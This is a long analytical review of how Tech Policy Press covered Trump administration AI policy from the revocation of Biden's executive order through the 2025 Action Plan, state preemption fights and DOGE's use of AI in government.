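# Tech Policy Press on the Trump administration's AI policy, from the end of Biden's AI order to the 2025 Action Plan

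## Tech Policy Press and the end of Biden's AI order

Tech Policy Press is a nonprofit online publication about technology and democracy. Its editors and contributors have followed the second Trump administration's AI policy since January 2025. The administration revoked President Biden's main order on AI, drew up a plan for American "dominance" in the technology, pushed federal agencies to adopt AI and, in 2026, returned to the question of testing advanced models before release.

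Justin Hendrix, the chief executive and editor, and Bryan Jones, who chairs the board, founded Tech Policy Press. Its "about" page gives its aim as "to advance a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy". The founders' own money and small donations paid for its start. Foundations now supply much of its budget. Its funders in 2025 included Reset.tech, MacArthur, Knight, Ford and the Omidyar Network, and the search company DuckDuckGo made a charitable gift. The outlet sells no sponsorships to businesses, and its editors say that donors have no part in editorial decisions.

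Tech Policy Press's contributor guidelines separate Analysis, which should explain a development from evidence, from Perspective, which should argue for what ought to happen. Outside contributors, whom the outlet does not pay, write much of both. Staff and fellows add reporting. The outlet also has a monthly roundup of US policy, a weekly newsletter and a podcast, which the Civic Tech Field Guide (2024), a directory of such projects, lists as The Sunday Show. Even the outlet's biography of Hendrix notes that his opinions are his own. Because the views in a signed piece are the author's, it is nearly always wrong to write that "Tech Policy Press argued" something.

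### What the order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. Most of it told federal agencies to study issues, write guidance, and report back by set deadlines. Section 4.2 reached furthest into private companies. According to the law firm Brownstein's chart of the order's tasks, the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered powerful general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security.

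Such a company had to tell the government about its training plans and about who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. It also had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behavior out of a model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them. Developers did not have to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model.

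The White House relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, for authority. Lawyers at Covington (2023) expected the duty not to affect most AI systems, because it applied only to models that posed a "serious risk" and met certain technical requirements. After the order, the administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to work with developers on testing.

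### Two orders in four days

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (White House, 2025), along with dozens of other Biden orders. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so (Federal Register, 2025). That plan became the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The new order also required officials to review "immediately" everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

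The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the duty to submit safety test results ended on January 20, along with rulemaking that agencies had proposed but not finished. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance told the association that completed reports and recommendations would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them. The day after the second order, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* that agencies had "essentially completed" the tasks in Biden's order, so the repeal had "little substantive impact".

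That is right about the one-off tasks, which were most of the order, but it seems wrong about section 4.2. The duty to report test results was ongoing, because every new model produces new results. From January 20 a developer could keep its red-team findings to itself, and the government did not return to the matter until June 2026, with a voluntary scheme that CIO Dive called a "striking about-face". The Council's analysts had a stronger case about what remained open. They expected the practical changes to come when the budget office's memos were rewritten, and they noticed that the new order did not mention the Safety Institute.

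Trump left other Biden policies in place, at least at first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he had not touched pending limits on AI chip exports and said he would not rescind a week-old Biden order meant to speed up data center construction. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, suggested in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (2025) that Trump's wish to see the industry grow might explain the exception. If so, Trump's choices were fairly consistent, since he kept support for building and ended the demand for safety information.

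### The January coverage and the case for revocation

Tech Policy Press's main account of that month was restrained. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2025), in *January 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, led with the TikTok ban and gave the two AI orders a bullet point each, under a general remark about "a sharp pivot" from the previous administration. (Lau and Tolentino work for a consulting firm, Freedman Consulting. One of their two co-authors, Ben Lennett, was the outlet's managing editor.) They did not explain what Biden's order had required, so a reader would not have learned that mandatory reporting of safety tests had just ended. They also described the action plan as a plan to suspend or revise Biden-era actions, but the order made that a separate task, to begin at once, and the plan was for pursuing dominance. Further down, they gave a single bullet to an item that deserved more space.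 Nearly 50 technology companies and civil society groups had written to Congress in support of the Safety Institute, so industry was not uniformly hostile to what Biden had built.

The roundup pointed readers to an essay from the previous summer, *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency*. In it, Nelson and Fields-Meyer (2024) called the order "the nation's best hedge against the risks posed by AI" and told Americans that without it, "You're on your own." They argued that the order directed agencies to use their existing powers against harms already under way, such as tenant-screening software that discriminates, and looming ones, such as AI tools that help someone engineer dangerous biological materials. The outlet disclosed that both had advised the Biden White House on technology and that Fields-Meyer had led work on parts of the order.

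This overstates the effect of the repeal. If the order worked by telling agencies to use powers they already had, then agencies kept those powers after it ended, and a person defrauded by an AI-enabled seller in February 2025 could still rely on fraud law. The repeal removed the instruction to use the powers. That is a real loss if agencies then do nothing, but a smaller one than the essay's list of abandoned victims implies.

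The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argued the opposite within days of the second order. Its analyst called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and objected to the length of his order, one of the longest in American history. The analyst said the budget office's memos pushed agency heads to "micromanage AI developments" although Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and that the White House had stretched the Defense Production Act, a statute meant to encourage production, to justify regulation. R Street wanted the government to return to a January 2020 budget office memo, from Trump's first term, which told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach. It also said that if Congress wanted a Safety Institute, it should pass a law to create one and set its limits.

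The legal complaint is the stronger of the two because it holds whether or not reporting test results is a good idea. Nelson and Fields-Meyer, who defend the order, partly concede the point when they write that the White House had acted "in want of leadership from Congress". A new president can also quickly revoke an order that rests on executive authority alone, as Trump did with this one.

The complaint about burden is less convincing, at least for companies. R Street offered no estimate of compliance costs, and Covington thought most AI systems fell outside the reporting duty. Agencies had to do most of the paperwork. R Street also overstated the break with Trump's first term. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution told the IAPP that "a lot of the broad strokes" of Biden's order resembled the first Trump administration's AI orders, which R Street held up as the model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian,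 a former Biden official, told the IAPP that the industry had long said it could govern itself voluntarily, and that the country was now "in the middle of a live experiment to see if this is true". He expected the repeal to embolden companies to pause their safety work.

### From safety to dominance

The change of vocabulary reached an international audience on February 11, 2025, when Vice President JD Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series that began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on AI safety. In *Paths Diverge at the Paris AI Action Summit*, a podcast episode about the summit, Hendrix (2025) said that nations in general were "moving decisively toward innovation and exploitation of this technology". He played clips of French President Emmanuel Macron on acceleration and of European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promising to cut red tape. Unlike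 them, Vance warned other governments that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign regulators putting more pressure on its technology companies, and he named two European laws as examples.

Hendrix showed his own opinion mostly through single words, as when he referred to a "supposed tension between regulation and innovation" and said that Vance "trumpeted" American dominance. But he aired Vance's main argument at length, including the claim that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", a serious point about who can afford compliance. The second half of the episode, from a conference in Washington, was also fairly mixed. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group friendly to new technology, said that European rules were already keeping AI products out of Europe. Olivia Zhu, who had worked on AI policy for Biden, worried about companies facing 50 different state frameworks.

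The episode left out two of Vance's lines. In one, he said he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but "to talk about AI opportunity". The R Street Institute quoted this approvingly near the top of *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. In the other, he qualified the point, saying the new emphasis did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window". Hodges (2025) reported that line in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* for the conservative Daily Signal. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Adamson and Madhani of the Associated Press.

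After leaving the Safety Institute out of Paris, the Trump administration renamed it. In late May 2025, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that a draft press release kept "safety" in the name and left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. The final version, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, dropped "safety" and named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The institute is part of NIST, however, and NIST's standards are voluntary.

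A month later, in the Tech Policy Press Perspective *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) interpreted the change as a move from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. "Safety", they argued, commits an institution to reducing harm broadly, including harm from future models, while "security" covers a narrower set of things that are easier to measure. They also analyzed the 10,068 public comments submitted for the AI Action Plan and found that close to 94% of those from civil society stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of those from Big Tech supported "accelerationism".

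The article relies too heavily on those numbers. People who write to the government about AI are not a representative sample of the public, and the three do not explain in the article how they sorted the comments. By their own figure, most of the Big Tech submissions were not accelerationist.

The Commerce Department's list of tasks only partly fits their reading. The renamed center would still test models for dangerous capabilities, under voluntary agreements with developers, and would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Those are among the gravest dangers that safety advocates raise. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". But the word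 "demonstrable" narrows the center's focus, since nobody can yet demonstrate most of the long-term risks that worried Carvão and colleagues. The center was also to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which is an odd task for a testing body. Vance had delivered the same message in Paris.

### Did citizens want looser rules?

On July 28, 2025, Tech Policy Press published an Analysis article, *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,961 people online in April 2025 with the polling firm Glocalities, in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. The samples matched each country's population aged 18 to 70 on age, gender, education and region. Respondents chose the three aspects of life they thought AI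 regulation should protect, and rated their agreement with six statements about how regulation should work.

Human rights came first in every country. Economic well-being came second in four, including the United States, while Danish and Dutch respondents put national security second. On the six statements, respondents in every country rejected the idea that companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions. They wanted government to decide when AI is safe and wanted a right to complain, but thought that only high-risk systems should face regulation. But many respondents were ambivalent about what kind of regulation they wanted, according to the full article, which the Dutch research program AlgoSoc (2025) reprinted.

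The survey suggests that in the spring of 2025 Americans did not, on the whole, want AI companies left entirely alone. It does not show that they wanted Biden's order back. The questions, as the article describes them, did not cover the order or its repeal, or offer a choice between stricter rules and faster progress. A preference for regulating only high-risk systems is consistent with Biden's narrow reporting duty, but also with a good deal of deregulation. The article's text gives neither percentages nor the number of American respondents. A single round of questions cannot support the conclusion that citizens are "growing increasingly frustrated." Morosoli, one of the researchers, has also expressed her own view on regulation, calling the claim that it hampers innovation a "misleading argument" in an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2025).

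In March 2025, two months after the revocation, the polling firm Change Research asked US voters about the trade-off between AI safety and innovation. In its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% wanted strict rules "even if it slows innovation", and 20% preferred fewer rules even at more risk. By October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

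*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five polls and shows that such figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. In September 2026, 77% of adults told Quinnipiac University that AI companies should slow down or stop "until their safety can be evaluated". About a week earlier, CBS News and YouGov left that phrase out of their question and got 55%. Among Republicans the CBS figure was only 41%, although 61% of Republicans in Navigator's poll wanted more regulation. It seems that quite a few of the president's own voters would like more rules for AI without wanting it to slow down.

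## The 2025 AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published the plan that Executive Order 14179 had called for in January. *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Tech Policy Press's news report from that day, describes the plan's three pillars. The first is faster innovation, which mostly means fewer rules. The second is infrastructure, which covers data centers, chip factories and the power to run them. The third is international diplomacy and security, under which the government would promote American AI to allies and tighten export controls aimed at China.

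Trump signed three executive orders the same day, roughly one for each pillar. The woke AI order limits which models agencies may buy. Another offers data center projects financial support, easier permitting and access to federal land. The third directs the Commerce Department to set up a program to export whole packages of American hardware, models and software. The orders bind federal agencies, while the plan is a long list of "recommended policy actions" with no legal force.

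In the plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risk. According to Lima-Strong's report, Tech Policy Press found that the terms "misinformation" and "climate change" did not appear in the framework, though it did call for a "diverse team" to inform decisions about AI and discussed environmental impact.

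Lima-Strong drew no conclusion from this, and others missed it. A week later, Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025), of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, accused the administration in *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation* of "excluding these domains from federal risk assessments". They had accepted the White House's account of what the framework contained. The instruction is good evidence of the administration's politics, but it would change the framework less than either side implied.

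### The supporters and one mixed verdict

*Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) collected 16 statements the day after the launch, including ten from critics and five from supporters.

Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, praised the plan's "regulatory humility" and said Biden's administration had tried to "command and control" the industry. His description is hard to reconcile with Biden's order, whose main requirement for companies was that a few of them report their test results. Linda Moore of TechNet, another industry group, welcomed the plan's steps on infrastructure, the workforce and regulatory barriers, and thanked the White House for its "willingness to work with industry".

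Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a better case, arguing that beating China takes a comprehensive effort and that the plan recognizes this by building infrastructure for developing models, removing rules that slow their development and use, and promoting exports. But Omaar added that Americans would need to see results such as lower energy bills and better healthcare before they supported the plan. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it "a wise policy course" but warned that a later administration could easily undo much of it unless Congress acted. Public Citizen, which disliked nearly everything in the plan, also predicted "policy whiplash". Both are probably right about this, since Biden's order lasted less than 15 months.

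Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the plan was about "increasing oversight of AI systems" while staying away from firm regulation. He welcomed its work on biosecurity, evaluations, incident response and interpretability (the study of why a model produces the output it does). But he called the plan's targeting of state safeguards "cause for concern".

The plan's text supports him. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces it in a database of AI policy documents. In it, the White House admitted that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" and recommended a research program on interpretability and control under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. NIST would write guidelines to help agencies test AI systems, and the renamed Safety Institute would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare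 methods. None of these items requires developers to share anything, so they do not replace the reporting duty that Trump had ended in January. Still, Public Citizen's essay leaves them all out, and Lima-Strong's report has only a clause on evaluating national security risks, so someone who read only those two pieces would think the plan had almost nothing on safety.

### Hendrix and three critics

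Hendrix recorded the podcast episode *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends* (Hendrix, 2025) on July 23, a few hours before Trump signed the orders. All three guests opposed the plan, and the only person heard supporting it was Trump, in clips from his speech. Sarah Myers West co-directs the AI Now Institute, which had helped bring together more than 100 organizations behind a rival "People's AI Action Plan". Maia Woluchem runs a program on infrastructure at the research group Data & Society, and Ryan Gerety directs the Athena Coalition.

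The guests made the harshest statements in the episode. Myers West said the administration was treating the corporate interest as the national interest. Gerety said that data centers use as much electricity as a city and may end up employing 20 people. She also said that the tech monopolies now "need an authoritarian government to hold up their power". Woluchem described people in eastern Pennsylvania who saw their choice as a data center or a jail.

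Hendrix said one could read the plan "almost as if" the federal government recognized "that it is in service to the tech firms in a way" and hoped to reach its own goals by helping them reach theirs. He called this "a kind of inversion" of how people usually think about industrial policy. Myers West replied that the inversion had already happened under Biden, whose national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the government needed to be a better customer to the industry. Hendrix agreed that it was "also apparent in things like the national security memo", a Biden document on AI, and said Trump's plan was in some ways a continuation.

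So Hendrix was not making a partisan complaint. He saw more continuity with Biden's policy than Lima-Strong, whose report stressed the split. The thanks from NetChoice and TechNet fit his reading, but the export controls do not fit it well because they reduce American companies' sales.

Hendrix also pushed back a little. He pointed out that some construction unions were excited about data centers, and asked what a local official should do when a town has few other offers. His clearest challenge came after Gerety called the plan's passage on ideological bias "the establishment of a censorship regime". Hendrix asked how it was censorship, when some listeners would think "it's the opposite" because the administration claimed to be freeing AI systems from censorship. Gerety conceded that one could read the text "in a generic way", as a call for accurate AI, but based the argument on context: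 the administration's pressure on universities, and travelers turned away at the border over posts about Palestine. That context is a fair reason to distrust the people who would apply the rule, though none of the speakers had yet seen the order.

### The woke AI order

The order is narrower than the debate about it. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) lets agencies buy large language models only if the models follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the transparency part of this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model.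 If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, it pays the cost of removing the model. OMB had 120 days to write the detailed guidance and could make exceptions for national security systems.

Public Citizen wrote that the order makes agencies reject models with "DEI-related training data or outputs". The order contains no rule about training data, and a developer that openly disclosed its choices would have a decent argument that it had complied. Public Citizen also suggested that models which repeat white supremacist narratives would pass, citing Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that had called itself "Mecha Hitler" and reportedly still won a defense contract. The order's truth-seeking principle, as written, would count against such a model, but it is unclear whether anyone would enforce it against Musk.

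The text of the order still supports their main charge, that it is not neutral. It names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion, and defines it to include the mere "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. All three of its examples show bias in the same political direction, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

In Iyer's collection, Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that the Constitution allows the government to choose what it buys but not to punish a developer for offering other customers a model with different ideas. On its face, the order respects that limit, and it states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace.

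The hesitation lasted about a year. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a new policy statement. It proposed that companies could be deceiving consumers and breaking the law if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The statement would cover products sold to anyone. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) notes the same contrast between accuracy and ideology in the woke AI order. Because the proposal concerns hidden objectives, a company could presumably protect itself by disclosing them. Even so, Gerety's worry looks more reasonable now than it did in Hendrix's office.

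### Regulators and permits

Branch and colleagues also wrote that the White House was instructing the FTC to "stand down" where its work might impede the industry. The plan's recommendation on investigations is milder. It asks the commission to review those begun under Biden to make sure they do not rest on theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", which the commission could do and still keep every case. But the three overlooked the next sentence, which supports their claim better. It recommends that the commission also review its final orders and consent decrees and try to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI, a provision Lima-Strong had noted on the first day. A company under a consent decree has already settled, so reopening the decree helps it more than dropping an inquiry would.

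The article's list of environmental changes is accurate. Agencies would create new exclusions from environmental review, extend a fast-track permit process to all eligible data centers, and explore a nationwide water permit that would let builders start without notifying regulators first. The article called these "evasions" of the law. That word is too strong for the exclusions, since the plan confines them to actions that "normally do not have a significant effect on the environment". It is more accurate for the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, where the plan recommends "streamlining or reducing regulations" without that limit.

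They went well beyond the plan's text on electricity, citing a page of it for the claim that federal energy regulators would move gas plants to the front of the queue and tilt market prices toward gas and coal. The plan's section on the grid does not name the regulator, gas or coal. It favors "dispatchable" power, meaning plants that operators can turn up on demand, and new sources such as advanced geothermal and nuclear. Gas and coal plants are dispatchable while wind and solar farms are not, so the inference is plausible, but the citation wrongly implies that the plan states it. The plan's sections on permits and power also do not support their forecast that Trump would use emergency powers to force data centers on Democratic states.

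They also complained that the plan's "regulatory sandboxes", where companies could test AI tools under a regulator's supervision, came without requirements for public disclosure. The recommendation does call for participants to commit to "open sharing of data and results", but it has no rules on liability, so the complaint holds on that point.

### The soft moratorium

The state moratorium began in Congress. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of the 2025 budget bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz's version tied the ban to federal broadband grants. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025), Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Cruz of holding $42 billion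 "hostage". The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The plan brought back part of the idea within weeks, in what Lima-Strong called a "soft moratorium". OMB would work with agencies that award AI-related grants to ensure they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit the money if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under a 1934 communications law. But the White House promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". At the launch, Trump called outright for a single federal standard.

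Writers from Public Citizen objected that nobody had defined "burdensome" or "unduly restrictive", which left states subject to federal officials' discretion. This is their best point. The test for grants is somewhat narrower than those terms suggest, since it covers only state rules that "may hinder" what the money is for, but that phrase could still cover a great deal. The writers also doubted that the FCC had the power to displace state laws, and noted that Republicans had long opposed giving it authority over the internet.

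On the podcast, Myers West said the threat might extend beyond AI funding. She was wrong about the plan's text, which specified "AI-related" funding, but she correctly anticipated where the policy was going.

Congress declined a second time when supporters tried to put a moratorium in the annual defense bill, according to Mondaq's *The Federal AI Preemption Push*. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Hendrix (2025) reported in the outlet's news story, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, that the Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states. The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and tie broadband money to a state's AI rules. The FCC would consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones, and the FTC would explain when federal law overrides state rules that make models alter "truthful outputs". The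 order does not itself cancel any state law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes.

Hendrix's story is mostly straight reporting, apart from the phrase "hit list" for Commerce's task. Two details could mislead. He described a "carve-out" for state laws on child safety and data centers, but the language he quoted protects them only from the bill the White House would propose to Congress, not from lawsuits. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, did promise at the signing to leave child safety laws alone. Hendrix also wrote that the final order lacked the draft's references to California and Colorado, but Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's was the only state law the order singled out.

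Three days after that story, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued in Tech Policy Press that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the dispute through the next year, in which the government seems to have won more through pressure than through law.

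The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that by June the department was the only agency to have met the order's deadlines, and Commerce had published neither its list nor its broadband notice. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's law, which required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in areas such as lending and hiring. The department argued that the law violated equal protection, partly because it exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* observed that the department's announcement did not mention the task force.

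No court had to decide, because Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement on May 14. In EPIC's view, it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The FTC still used Colorado's law as its example in July, when it proposed that such a law is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It did so although the administration's own plan had called for more action on deepfakes.

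The threat to broadband funds may have mattered more than the lawsuits. Louisiana legislators halted AI bills after the White House threatened the state's funds, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. The national effect is less clear. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, an analysis for Tech Policy Press, counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 a year earlier. The number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29. States that had passed none had more broadband money at stake on average, but California alone accounted for the gap, and Babwah Brennen expected California to pass AI laws later in the year.

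Babwah Brennen found a bigger change in what states chose to regulate. Broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had pioneered, nearly disappeared. Laws on companion chatbots and data centers spread in both Republican and Democratic states, and the order had listed child safety and data centers as topics Congress could leave to the states. But the order explains only part of the change, because he thinks both topics would have drawn attention anyway, and Colorado had been arguing over its law for years.

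Congress has meanwhile moved toward a narrower override of state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave general consumer law and protections for minors alone. In November Trahan, whose party takes control of the House in January, went further and called for a federal floor that would let stricter state laws stand.

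## DOGE and the use of AI in government

The administration began its most disputed attempt to make agencies adopt more AI six months before the Action Plan urged them to do so. On his first day in office, Trump turned the US Digital Service, a White House technology team founded in 2014, into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), with Elon Musk in charge. He told it to modernize federal technology and make the government more efficient. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer, took over technology at the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, and soon outlined an "AI-first strategy".

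### Salvaggio's "AI coup"

On February 9, *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025) described a coup taking place "cubicle by cubicle in federal agencies". Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who was a fellow at Tech Policy Press, outlined a sequence that begins when officials declare that AI can do civil servants' work. The AI only has to look like a plausible competitor until the administration has dismissed the people who do that work. Their knowledge leaves with them, and control of the institution passes to whoever writes the chatbot's instructions. Then the system fails, and the government has to bring in more contractors, because only the people who built it can fix it.

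In a recording, Shedd told his new team that a smaller government would be a "huge opportunity for technology and automation to come in full force".

The dismissals happened too, but AI seems to have had little to do with most of them. Firings and resignations shrank the federal workforce by about 250,000, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Many of those who left were recent hires still on probation, whom the administration could dismiss easily without using AI as a pretext.

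Salvaggio's claim about control is harder to judge. Whoever writes a chatbot's standing instructions has power over what it tells people, which is why the woke AI order addresses them. But that power gives them control only if the chatbot is running something important. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the AI uses for which agencies gave a status in 2025 were still at the pilot stage or earlier. In Salvaggio's account, the first sign that the coup was complete would be software taking over Congress's control of spending, and no one has reported that this has happened.

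Contractors helped develop 72% of the AI systems in full use whose developers are known. That fits Salvaggio's prediction, but contractors already dominated federal technology. DOGE probably made agencies more dependent on them when it fired a third of the Digital Service's staff and closed 18F, a GSA team that helped agencies improve their technology. This result did not require a national crisis. Salvaggio also offered no evidence for the claim that technology executives "must know" their systems are unsuitable and are counting on them to fail.

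Salvaggio called it a "delusion" to think that "word prediction technologies" can make meaningful inferences about the world. This premise was debatable in early 2025 and is untenable now that models prove new theorems and finish long software projects. Salvaggio's forecast of inevitable failure also loses much of its support, because it rested on the claim that no AI system was suited to governing.

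But the essay ends with "Ask who controls them", a question that matters even if the machines work well. If anything, it matters more then, because an agency can drop a chatbot that fails but will probably keep one that does an official's job well, which would leave power with whoever sets its instructions. Salvaggio seems to have partly recognized this, since he also advises opponents not to base their case on the technical limits of particular systems.

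### What DOGE was reported to be using

When Salvaggio wrote, little was known about the tools themselves. By May 1, there was enough reporting for Larkin (2025) to compile an inventory of them for Tech Policy Press, *100 Days of DOGE*, drawing mostly on other publications.

| Tool or practice | Outlet Larkin credits | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
| GSAi, a chatbot for 1,500 GSA employees | The Atlantic, for Shedd's remarks on automation | GSA confirmed it and said work on it began under Biden |
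| CamoGPT, which the Army used to search its records for mentions of diversity programs | Wired | The Army confirmed the use but did not explain how the model works |
| AutoRIF, software that helps agencies plan layoffs | Wired, from screenshots that appeared to show DOGE editing the code | Larkin gives no response |
| AI software that reviewed Education Department spending, using sensitive records | The Washington Post | Larkin gives no response |
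| A language model that judged replies to the "five bullet points" emails | NBC, from three unnamed sources | Musk denied it |
| AI monitoring of federal employees' communications | Reuters, then the Guardian on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | The EPA denied using AI for personnel decisions with DOGE |
| A combined database for immigration enforcement | CNN, with Wired on health department data | Larkin gives no response |

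GSA's own staff built GSAi over 18 months, though Salvaggio had presented it as part of Musk's plan. The Biden administration had disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development, according to Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*. GSAi's purpose was different. Shedd suggested that "coding agents" of this kind could replace employees across the government.

Two other entries may not belong on the list. Larkin calls AutoRIF an AI tool, but the Defense Department developed it more than 20 years ago, and it is probably ordinary software. CamoGPT was an Army tool, and Larkin does not say that DOGE had any role in it.

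On February 22, 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, told all federal employees to list five things they had done that week or risk losing their jobs. Three anonymous sources told NBC that a language model read the answers to decide whose work was "mission critical". Musk, who had an obvious interest in denying this, replied that language models were "not needed here" and that the point was to see whether employees "had a pulse". It is still unclear which account is correct.

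Outside organizations warned their staff that an AI tool was monitoring their calls and meetings with the EPA. The agency said it was looking at AI to make its work more efficient and denied using such tools in personnel decisions, but neither statement rules out the monitoring.

The reports about the Education Department and the immigration database are the most serious, mainly because of the data involved. CNN reported that DOGE was combining records from the tax, Social Security and health agencies, with support from the software company Palantir, to find people with civil immigration violations as well as criminal suspects. People gave the government those records for different reasons. The danger would be much the same if the software searching them used no AI.

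Larkin also reported that 48 Democratic lawmakers had written to Russell Vought with ten questions about DOGE's AI, including whether it used Musk's model, Grok. The article calls Vought the director of OPM, but he runs OMB, as Salvaggio had written. The error matters because OPM sent the emails and held the personnel files, while OMB writes the rules for how agencies use AI.

The article ends by calling DOGE's use of AI "fundamentally anti-democratic". It attributes this view to "many observers" but quotes only Salvaggio. Tech Policy Press labeled the article "Analysis", which fits the inventory, but the ending is opinion.

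### Three views of AI in public hands

The next day the outlet published *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power* (Gordon and Kleiman, 2025). The two professors agreed that DOGE was using AI to "monopolize control" of public data, but their remedy was more AI, in the hands of residents. Their main example was a Boston neighborhood where residents were using AI to connect years of community meeting transcripts with live crime data. The residents would own the resulting chatbot and use it to press the city on crime prevention.

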